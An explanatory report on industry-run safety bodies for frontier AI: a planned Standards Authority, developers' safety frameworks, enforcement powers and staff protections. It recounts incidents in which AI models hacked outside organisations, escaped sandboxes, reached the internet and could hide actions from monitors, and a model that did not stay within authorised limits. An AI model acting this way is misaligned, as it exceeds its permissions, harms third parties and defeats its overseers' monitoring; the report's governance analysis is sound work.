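# Industry-run safety bodies for frontier AI developers: how they are set up, funded and given power to enforce

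## What an industry-run safety body is and what powers it can have

An industry-run safety body is an organisation that competing companies create, pay for and largely govern to set common safety rules for them and check that they comply. Stockbrokers in the United States have one, and so do the operators of American nuclear power plants. In September 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning another, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which would have no government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

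### The vocabulary

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. People disagree about where to draw that line, which determines which companies the rules cover. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, include any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best on a broad range of tests, and they count companies that greatly extend an existing model as well as those that train one from scratch. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, would start with the amount of computation used in training, which is easier to measure. His threshold is 10²⁶ operations, which only a handful of models on the market exceed; the European Union's AI Act uses a similar test set at 10²⁵. Thomas concedes that this measures the scale of training and not capability, and it may be becoming a worse guide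 to capability. A developer can run a smaller model for longer on each answer, or have it make many attempts, and Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, estimates that 10²⁴ training operations might then achieve what would otherwise take 10²⁶.

Several developers publish a safety framework, which is a company's own policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is one example. Each company can rewrite its own framework, and the frameworks need not match. A standard is a written set of requirements that many organisations can adopt and an outsider can check. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, contains requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work. ISO/IEC 23894 offers guidance on AI risk but sets no requirements that an organisation could fail to meet.

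Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic examination, by a qualified party, of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to establish whether its statements are accurate or it meets the applicable standards. Certification is the formal statement that an organisation or product has passed such a check. A certifier must first be equipped for the work. The standards authority of Eswatini and its partner AICE Africa hope to certify AI systems, but only once they have qualified staff, validated test methods and accreditation (a check on the certifier), according to allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre*.

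A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is an industry-run body that makes and enforces binding rules for its members, often under powers that a government grants and supervises. In the American form, as Thomas describes it, membership is compulsory, the industry funds the organisation, and a government agency can direct or veto what it does. The rules have the force of law, and a member that objects can appeal to the agency and then to a federal court. Most proposals for AI use as their model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A safety body that companies set up on their own has neither compulsory membership nor a government supervisor.

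### What it is not

A trade association also belongs to the companies in an industry, but it represents them and pools their knowledge rather than policing them. The closest example among AI organisations is the Frontier Model Forum. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded it with aims that included safety and industry standards (李, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article for a Chinese financial news site). The boundary between a trade association and a self-regulatory body is therefore blurred, and Ansari classes the Forum as self-regulation that relies on reputation, contract and pressure between companies.

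A technical standards committee writes requirements and leaves others to check compliance. JTC-21, a joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, writes the technical standards for the EU's AI Act. Most of its members come from industry. Academics and civil-society groups may join, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that few do, often because they lack the resources or don't know that they can.

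A private auditor checks developers but has no authority over the industry as a whole. METR, a research non-profit that tests frontier models, does this kind of work. Demand for it is about to grow because six companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, promised the White House that they would each hire an external auditor by the end of December 2026. The White House statement, quoted in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), gives the companies until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place, so they may hire the auditors a month before the standards exist.

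A government regulator gets its authority from a statute and answers to a government, so it doesn't need the companies' consent. Australia announced a regulator for frontier AI in November 2026. Companies would have to report incidents rapidly, give independent evaluators access and publish safety frameworks, or face "significant penalties". According to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman, the government has not yet defined which companies and models the regime would cover.

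### The powers, from weakest to strongest

A safety body's power over a company comes from some mix of access, contract and law. Access means its staff can see the company's models and records and talk to its employees. A contract is a promise that a member company has signed and a court can enforce. Law also applies to companies that have not signed a contract.

1. Publish advice. The body recommends good practice. It needs expertise and little else, since nobody has to comply. The ten principles for human-centred AI that King Charles and a group of technology companies set out in December 2026 belong here. Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic helped to develop them, and Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that they are not intended to prescribe a regulatory system.

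2. Collect incident reports. Members tell the body when a model causes harm or slips its controls, and the others learn from it. A contract has to settle what counts as an incident and how quickly to report it; otherwise each company picks its own moment. In June 2026 an OpenAI model broke into an Australian government portal for health statistics. OpenAI told the government in September, by a message to a general inbox that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Fear of lawsuits also keeps companies quiet, and Ansari recommends the practice of aviation, which separates the reporting of mishaps from liability for them. A contract can restrain only the members that sign it. Protection from everyone else's lawsuits takes a law.

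3. Inspect. Here the body needs access above all. Companies now grant it at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements, write Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. They would put several years of funding and access into the same agreement, so that a company cannot quietly withdraw either. The depth of the access determines how much an inspection can prove. Brundage and colleagues distinguish four levels of assurance. At the lower levels the auditor leans heavily on what the company provides, and at the highest the auditor can rule out significant deception. They place the best current practice at the first level and consider the top two not yet feasible.

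4. Rate. The body grades its members or certifies that they have passed. This requires comparable inspections of all of them, and a measure that deserves trust. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that one exists: models outgrow the tests, results carry errors that nobody reports, and a developer may change a model the week after its examination. They advise certifying a company's processes and its continuous monitoring instead of one model on one day. A grade also needs an audience that acts on it, such as insurers or large customers.

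5. Publicise failures. A company that the body names may lose reputation and business. The member has to agree to this in advance, by contract, because inspectors learn most of what they know in confidence. The body also needs a way to publish a failure without showing criminals how to exploit it. Nguyen and colleagues propose public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified treatment for details of dangerous capabilities.

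6. Fine. A membership contract can include penalties. But a company that finds a fine too high can resign, unless a law makes membership compulsory. Even for a body with a statute behind it, Thomas expects mostly lighter sanctions, such as extra testing for a borderline model, and leaves substantial fines to the government supervisor.

7. Expel. A clause in the contract is enough to throw a member out. Whether the member minds is another matter. After leaving a voluntary body it can go on selling its models as an outsider, meaning a developer that the rules do not bind. Expulsion hurts when something valuable depends on good standing. Thomas suggests government purchases, which the executive branch could limit to developers that comply with approved standards. A statute could go further and make membership a condition of doing business.

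8. Block a release. The body keeps a model off the market until it passes. In July 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all favoured bodies able to limit access to models judged too dangerous, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. Under the plan of Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling in the United States. Companies could promise each other the same thing by contract. A member with enough money at stake might still break the promise, and outsiders would never have made it, so a dependable block needs law. The US government has already used such force without any industry body: the Commerce Department imposed export controls that made Anthropic disable its Fable 5 model, Thomas recounts, and lifted them after informal negotiations.

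This order is rough, since bad publicity can hurt a company more than a modest fine. The clearer division is between publicity and fines. A body can use the powers up to and including publicity if it has access to the company and a contract with it. Fines and the powers that come after them are only as strong as the company's reasons not to leave.

### Why companies would want one, and why others are wary

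A company that delays a model for more safety work may lose business to a competitor that does not, but a shared rule would delay both equally. One careless developer could also cause a disaster that turns the public and governments against all of them, yet it alone keeps the money it saved by cutting corners. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats this as a free-rider problem and concludes that the firms need some way to police each other. Brundage and colleagues add that customers cannot easily tell careful developers from careless ones, since both can make the same claims and careless developers spend less to make them. However, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, and his company holds that each developer should answer for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch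 AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

The main doubt is that the companies would be judging themselves. Nguyen and colleagues compare the arrangement to credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the issuers whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Ansari rated twenty methods of governing AI models in use and found that industry self-regulation was the weakest of four settings for applying them. Three of the methods cannot work under self-regulation because they need an independent party to vouch for the evidence, and the companies are the only standard-setters. He acknowledges that this result depends on his definition of self-regulation, which excludes a consortium that brings in accredited laboratories or independent auditors. Such a consortium might score better.

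This doubt predates the current plans. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) called self-regulation an important first step but thought it unlikely to protect the public sufficiently without government intervention, such as an authority able to penalise developers or a licence for releasing a model. Their co-authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Thomas, writing three years later, replies that industry can capture any regulator, so that it comes to serve the companies it oversees. In his view, an SRO at least allows for defences, such as a board on which independent members outnumber those from industry. He assumes a statute and a supervisor, however, so these defences are less reassuring for a body that has neither.

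### Five questions to ask of any such body

- Who is bound? A voluntary body binds the companies that join, for as long as they stay. In a compulsory one, the answer turns on the definition of a frontier developer and on who may change it.
- Who pays? The companies almost certainly do. What matters is whether one of them can reduce its payment after an unwelcome finding.
- Who can look? Inspectors may see only the finished product, or they may also see internal models, training records and staff. They may have a right to enter, or they may have to ask each time.
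- What does a breach cost? The figure to set beside any sanction is what the company stood to gain by breaking the rule, including the business it won by releasing early.
- Who can overrule it? The SEC can add to or delete the rules of the SROs it supervises. Where no agency has that power, the last word belongs to the body's own board, and the companies whose models it has just failed may hold seats there.

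## What a company's own safety team can enforce

Every frontier developer already employs people who do part of the work of a shared safety body. A company-run safety team tests one developer's models, advises or decides on their release, and answers only to that developer. It can examine unfinished models, training records and internal messages that an outside inspector would have to negotiate to see. Its weakness is that the company can overrule it. How much this matters depends first on each company's written procedure.

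### From test to release

At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, staff produce most of the evidence. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three capability areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in any of them needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. In August 2026, after a few days of test results and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then unreleased. It published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the next day. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is also based on capability levels at which a model would need further safeguards.

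Anthropic has moved away from fixed pass marks. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, the company's experts write a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers the dangers, the test evidence and the safeguards, and explains whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. It does not accompany each release, but Anthropic promises a separate analysis for any release significantly more capable than the models it has already analysed.

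The testers do not make the final decision. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews their results and makes a recommendation, but the chief executive, or someone he designates, decides and may accept any remaining risk. At Anthropic, the chief executive decides together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who also interprets the company's policy and receives complaints that the company has broken it. The policy has no rule for disagreements between them. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from February 2025, required a corporate governance body to approve the safety case (a written argument that the model is safe enough) before general release. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 revision, calls the new governance section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment.

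A board can overrule management, and OpenAI's framework expressly allows its board to reverse a decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review what management has done. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect some of the company's directors, normally receive a Risk Report after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. Management needs explicit approval from both bodies only when a decision to go ahead depends heavily on a comparison with the risks that other developers' models already pose.

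Outsiders see only part of a company's internal safety work. OpenAI promised in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) to publish its findings with each frontier release. Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports with redactions, discloses where it made them, and gives the full text to at least 200 employees. It has to give the public an outside review only if a report covers "highly capable" models and the redactions would prevent a reader from judging its conclusions. The Trust can also request a review, public or private, and must approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. Roughly once a year, a separate outside check covers whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether it judged the risks well. Google DeepMind says in *Frontier safety* that it involves external parties "where required or appropriate".

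Anthropic sets a high bar for calling a model "highly capable". The model must be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress must have doubled in pace, plausibly because of automated research. Anthropic revised the second test in July so that a model does not meet it if overall progress holds steady, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which is a sensible aim. But the threshold also determines when the company owes the public an outside review, and the company can change it. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic may publish them on the day they take effect. Anthropic made four sets of changes between the February 2026 rewrite and July.

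OpenAI has revised its Preparedness Framework less often. In May 2026 it added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit new rules in California and the European Union. The new document has chapters on accepting risk, assigning responsibility and changing the framework. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach.

### Promises that depend on rivals

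All three companies' rules include provisions about competitors. When OpenAI introduced its current framework, it wrote that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Before doing so, it must rigorously confirm that the situation has changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment and stay more protective than the rival. The reasoning is that one company's restraint prevents less harm if a dangerous capability is already available elsewhere. The last condition limits how far OpenAI can weaken its safeguards, but does not keep them at their original level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical reading of the document, argues that the original level is also vague. It concludes that the framework "isn't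 much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards do not specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide.

Google DeepMind's version 2.0 had a broader clause with fewer conditions. The company recommended its safeguards to the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

Anthropic's change attracted the most attention because its earlier promise was the firmest. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) summarised the original policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated what Anthropic will do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the industry. Anthropic now writes of these recommendations that "we cannot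 commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while the rest continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

Three commitments tied to competitors replaced the old pledge:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
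- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will match or exceed their safeguards and delay until it can.
- If one competitor adopts a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay.

These leave out the situation that looks most likely, a close race in which at least one rival has weak safeguards. In that case Anthropic promises only that it "would strongly consider pausing". If it justifies going ahead by arguing that others already pose similar risks, it must publish an analysis of the competition and describe what it did to press for regulation. Anthropic can still use this exception, but the embarrassment of doing so is some deterrent.

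In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky defends Anthropic's rewrite of its policy by pointing out that the company could always revise it and had always warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. On his account, the old pledge was weaker than many readers supposed. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research centre, also says it would rather a company be candid about its constraints than make commitments it will not follow in practice. But GovAI worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and notes that the new reports still rely largely on the company's self-reporting.

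All of these clauses are hard to apply in practice because a company has to know what its rivals are doing. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which of its scenarios applies. OpenAI requires itself to confirm a competitor's lapse rigorously, yet it wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that it had paused training in September 2026 without knowing what standards its competitors were applying. A body that inspected all the companies could supply this information, even if it had no power to punish them.

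### When the companies held back

Internal control stopped work several times in 2026, at some expense. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 18 August 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. The month before, OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models intended for deployment. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). It let METR and Redwood Research, another outside safety organisation, examine internal records of the Hugging Face attack, so outsiders could check the reason for the pauses better than they could check the pauses themselves.

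In a post on 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic reported a narrower stop. By its own account, it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. A month before the post, it had disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

OpenAI's second pause was wider, covering both training and internal use of its most capable models. It followed an incident on 20 September, when an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of internet addresses, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) recounts. OpenAI then set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day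 pause over security concerns* quotes the company's admission that agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, using previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI added that it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. It made repairs, barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October.

The public learned of the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before, METR and Redwood had published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year, which found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had patched every vulnerability affecting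 its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI designed the test for ending its September pause, judged the result and restarted on its own authority. It may well have judged correctly, but a competitor deciding whether to match the pause could rely only on OpenAI's own account. OpenAI later wrote that the pause came at a "real competitive cost".

On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. Moveable Feed's *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026), an opinion newsletter, called this one of the clearest recent examples of a company slowing down because it could not trust a model's behaviour, and noted that OpenAI had stopped "at least for now". Of all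 the episodes, this is the best evidence that a safety team can persuade a company to hold back a finished product, but it is hard to check because outsiders cannot test a model that stays inside the company.

Anthropic announced another pause on 30 November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks, from November to January, and assigned technical staff to safety and security projects in the meantime. The company will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Amodei called the training delay proactive and said that no safety or security problem had prompted it.

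He also described the delays as costly, but *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, eleven days after the company went public. The rise suggests that restraint does not always scare investors, though one day's trading doesn't measure how many customers a company may lose over six weeks.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the sequel to his September call for a slowdown, Amodei argues that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term sacrifice and sometimes does not. The two claims are compatible. Amodei calls the new measures voluntary first steps that he hopes to formalise over time, and until then Anthropic can reverse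 them at will.

### How well companies keep their word

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025) graded sixteen companies on the pledges they had made to the US government from 2023 onwards. They turned the pledges into a detailed rubric and scored each company on what it had disclosed publicly. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was 52%. Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy a model. The average for that category was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

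A zero on this rubric means that a company published no evidence, but it may still have guarded its weights well. The study is therefore stronger evidence of secrecy than of broken promises, although the two are hard to tell apart for outsiders who are supposed to rely on a pledge.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, grades more broadly. For the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, independent experts marked eight developers on 35 indicators in six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of systems much more capable than today's. These marks depend on the judges' view of good practice, not on whether a company did what it promised. Google DeepMind objected that the July 2025 edition did not take account of all the company's safety work.

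Companies also assess their own progress on safety. Anthropic publishes safety goals with target dates, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records one that it met almost three months early. The goal was to develop an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons that would do at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic built an automated system, compared the system's findings with the outsiders' on its biological weapons safeguards between April and September, and declared the goal complete on 6 October. The goal was more specific than most pledges, so Anthropic could have publicly failed to meet it, but the company chose the goal, ran the comparison and decided that it had met it.

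### The position of the staff

Everything above depends on employees being willing to bring bad news to their employer. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three of its safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. They allege that OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak, who had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, wrote that the only reason the company gave him, orally and without details, was the way he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in the post, which The Indian Express reproduces in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

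OpenAI denies this. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company responded with an internal memo and a public statement. OpenAI maintains that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also said it agreed with the recommendations in their open letter and remained committed to outside evaluators. Balesni denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

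An outsider cannot tell from these statements who is right, but the damage the researchers describe does not depend on the answer, because colleagues who merely suspect that the researchers were punished have a reason to keep quiet. Written protections can help. Anthropic's policy, for example, offers anonymous reporting, promises protection from retaliation, and sends complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to at least one board member. But the company also decides whether it has kept these promises. The three researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the board of the company that had dismissed them.

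## Choosing the founders, members and mandate

A shared body would give safety staff somewhere to take a warning other than their own employer's board. Whether it acted on the warning would depend on choices its founders make before it inspects anything: which companies join, who sits on the board, how they vote, how a member leaves and which models the rules cover. SAFA is a useful case because its founders had settled few of these choices when the plan became public. They had also already lost the government, an important part of the original design.

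### From an essay to a working group

The plan began with Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay of 14 July 2026. Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI, based on FINRA and overseen by the federal government. It would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories to test models, and could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. He had worked on the plan for months and shown it to virtually every major AI company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026). He decided to publish because he was concerned about the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, which he called a "warning shot".

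The reception was friendly, even from rivals. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea. OpenAI's Sam Altman called it "thoughtful", and Elon Musk thought it was a good starting point. Kahn also cites a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that the White House was considering a body of this kind under the SEC and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the proposal.

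The White House plan then stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李 attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Both accounts draw on The Information's unnamed sources, and both may be right. 李 adds that the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government went further. If that is correct, the founders were not trying to escape a supervisor, since they had asked for one and not got it.

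The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported, again from unnamed sources, that the three companies were already in talks before Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September called for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. The firmest evidence that the project exists came on 15 September, when OpenAI said publicly that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body and that the idea came from Hassabis's proposal, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

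Almost everything else rests on people whom The Information did not name in its report of 24 September. They supplied the tentative name and the timetable, a launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They also described a working group that was discussing who should lead. In 李's account, the names under discussion for senior posts included:

- Sriram Krishnan, a former AI policy adviser to the Trump administration
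- Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden
- Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state
- David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and venture capitalist

The possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation. ETV Bharat reported that the companies had approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive but had not contacted everyone on the list, and that some candidates may have dropped out.

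SAFA's launch was still unconfirmed in early December 2026. Archyde, a news aggregator, reported a formal launch around the start of October, but no known statement from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic supports this. An October launch would also have been abrupt, since a week earlier the working group had not chosen a chief executive or decided who could join. It is safer to treat SAFA as a plan until one of its founders confirms the launch. Hassabis gave up running Google's AI work in August. He is now chair of Google DeepMind and intends to spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

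### What the body would do

SAFA has four planned functions. It would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, spell out how they should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and run a system for qualifying independent auditors. The work on commitments could matter a great deal, because a company that has promised "adequate" safeguards can hardly break that promise until somebody else defines "adequate".

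The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members wanted it to run tests in addition to those of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Commerce Department that tests frontier models under voluntary arrangements. They doubted that CAISI had the resources to keep up. CAISI also lost its director, Chris Fall, who resigned in July after about three months in the job, Kahn reported.

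There is a reasonable case for leaving testing to others, because a body that writes the standard, runs the test and approves the auditors has nobody to catch its mistakes. But a body without its own testers must rely on others to tell it what a model can do. In the July plan, Hassabis wanted the developers to help with the early tests while the body learned to write its own, which it would then keep secret so that nobody could tune a model to pass them. That sequence seems sensible for SAFA as well, provided that the founders fund the later stage rather than just promise to.

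The reported list does not include the power to keep a model off the American market or the power to coordinate a slowdown, two of the strongest in the July plan. Stan notes that SAFA's enforcement powers are still undefined.

### Why not use the body they already have

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded with Microsoft in July 2023. The founders opened it to companies that build and deploy frontier models, show a commitment to safety and contribute to the joint work. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Representatives of the member companies sit on its operating board. The Forum publishes technical reports on subjects such as model testing and safety frameworks, and it helped set up a fund for outside safety research. In 2025 it announced an agreement among members to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. It cannot make a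 member test a model, publish the result or delay a release.

| | Frontier Model Forum | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | SAFA as reported, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Four founders, then Amazon and Meta | Any developer whose model reaches set benchmarks | Three founders; further membership undecided |
| Board | Representatives of the members | Mostly independent, with seats for industry, government and open-source developers | Not known |
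| Government supervisor | None | Yes | None |
| Tests models itself | No | Yes | Undecided |
| Can block a release | No | Later, once testing becomes compulsory | No such power reported |

The founders want a second body that does more than the Forum. According to 李, SAFA would be better able to carry out its decisions and could take a direct part in testing. The founders may have chosen not to give the Forum these tasks because it works by agreement among its members and would struggle to impose anything on a member such as Meta, whose chief executive opposes common safety standards. This reason is inferred from the Forum's membership list, and none of the founders has given it publicly.

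A person who had taken part in the Forum's work was unimpressed by the new plan, telling The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating another institution, which may not solve the problem. The Forum's record gives this criticism some support. Its members shared research for three years without agreeing on a common rule that one of them could break. SAFA will differ in practice only if an auditor can report that a founder has failed and the founder must then act on the report.

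### A few leaders or the whole industry

Three companies can agree faster than thirty. They run into the same dangerous capabilities at about the same time and have similar staff to deal with them. They also have more to lose from a rival's accident than a small developer does. But their rules don't bind anyone else, including companies close behind. A body of three American companies would have had no power over Moonshot, the Chinese company whose Kimi K3 model almost equalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Kahn described the shock at that model in the same July newsletter.

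A voluntary accord made with the White House in autumn 2026 has a wider membership than SAFA. SAFA's three founders, SpaceX, Meta and Nvidia all promised to hire external auditors. Each company will also aim to have an independent committee of its own board review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Meta could sign because the accord leaves every company in charge of its own checks. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the accord as a path towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

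The other agreement is the Paris call for AI safety and security, which ten AI companies and six governments had backed by November. The companies promised to allow some independent testing and to develop and follow common technical standards. Google and Meta did not join, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the promises. Both agreements attracted more companies than SAFA by requiring less of them. These are only two cases, but they suggest that founders who insist on wide membership from the start will get weak rules.

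The founders would probably do better to start small and write the terms for admitting new members into the founding document. If they wait, they will be negotiating with competitors who by then have something to gain from joining, and they will be tempted to demand something in return for admission. Microsoft would be an early test of those terms. It helped found the Forum and its chief executive backed Hassabis's idea, but it is not one of the three companies reported to be building SAFA.

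### Voluntary or compulsory, and how to leave

Hassabis would make reviews compulsory only once voluntary testing had proved "effective and robust". This order has some merit, because early tests will contain mistakes, and a mistaken result does less damage when it cannot keep a product off the market. Kahn adds that a voluntary start was more likely to win the Trump administration's approval, since the administration had repeatedly rejected a licensing regime.

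The plan is weakest at the move from voluntary to compulsory testing. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now directs research at the safety non-profit LawZero, made a similar point to Kahn's readers, saying he understood the pragmatic case but wanted a clear roadmap from voluntary to mandatory. Hassabis did not specify who would decide that the tests were good enough, or by when, and companies that dislike the results can always find another flaw in the method. SAFA also cannot make testing compulsory without a government, because three companies have no power to close the American market to a fourth. It could commit in advance to ask for legislation after, say, a fixed number of completed reviews, with the independent board members judging whether the tests had worked.

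Until a law makes membership compulsory, a safety body depends largely on its exit terms to keep members bound. The public reports contain no exit rules for SAFA. Easy exit makes joining a smaller commitment, which helps in the first year, but it also lets a company leave in the week an inspector finds a problem. A twelve-month notice period would prevent this, as would a clause that keeps a member bound for any model it has already submitted and any investigation under way. The body should also announce resignations immediately, because customers may otherwise keep relying on a membership that has ended.

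The safety policies of OpenAI and Anthropic both allow weaker safeguards when rivals have weaker ones. If one founder left SAFA and released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, the others would have grounds to loosen their own. A notice period would at least give the remaining founders and governments some months to respond before that happened.

### Who sits on the board, and how they vote

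Company representatives on a board know the technology and can commit their companies to the board's decisions, but they will find it awkward to punish a member company. Independent board members have less commercial stake in the decisions, but they may depend on the companies for information and may have worked for them.

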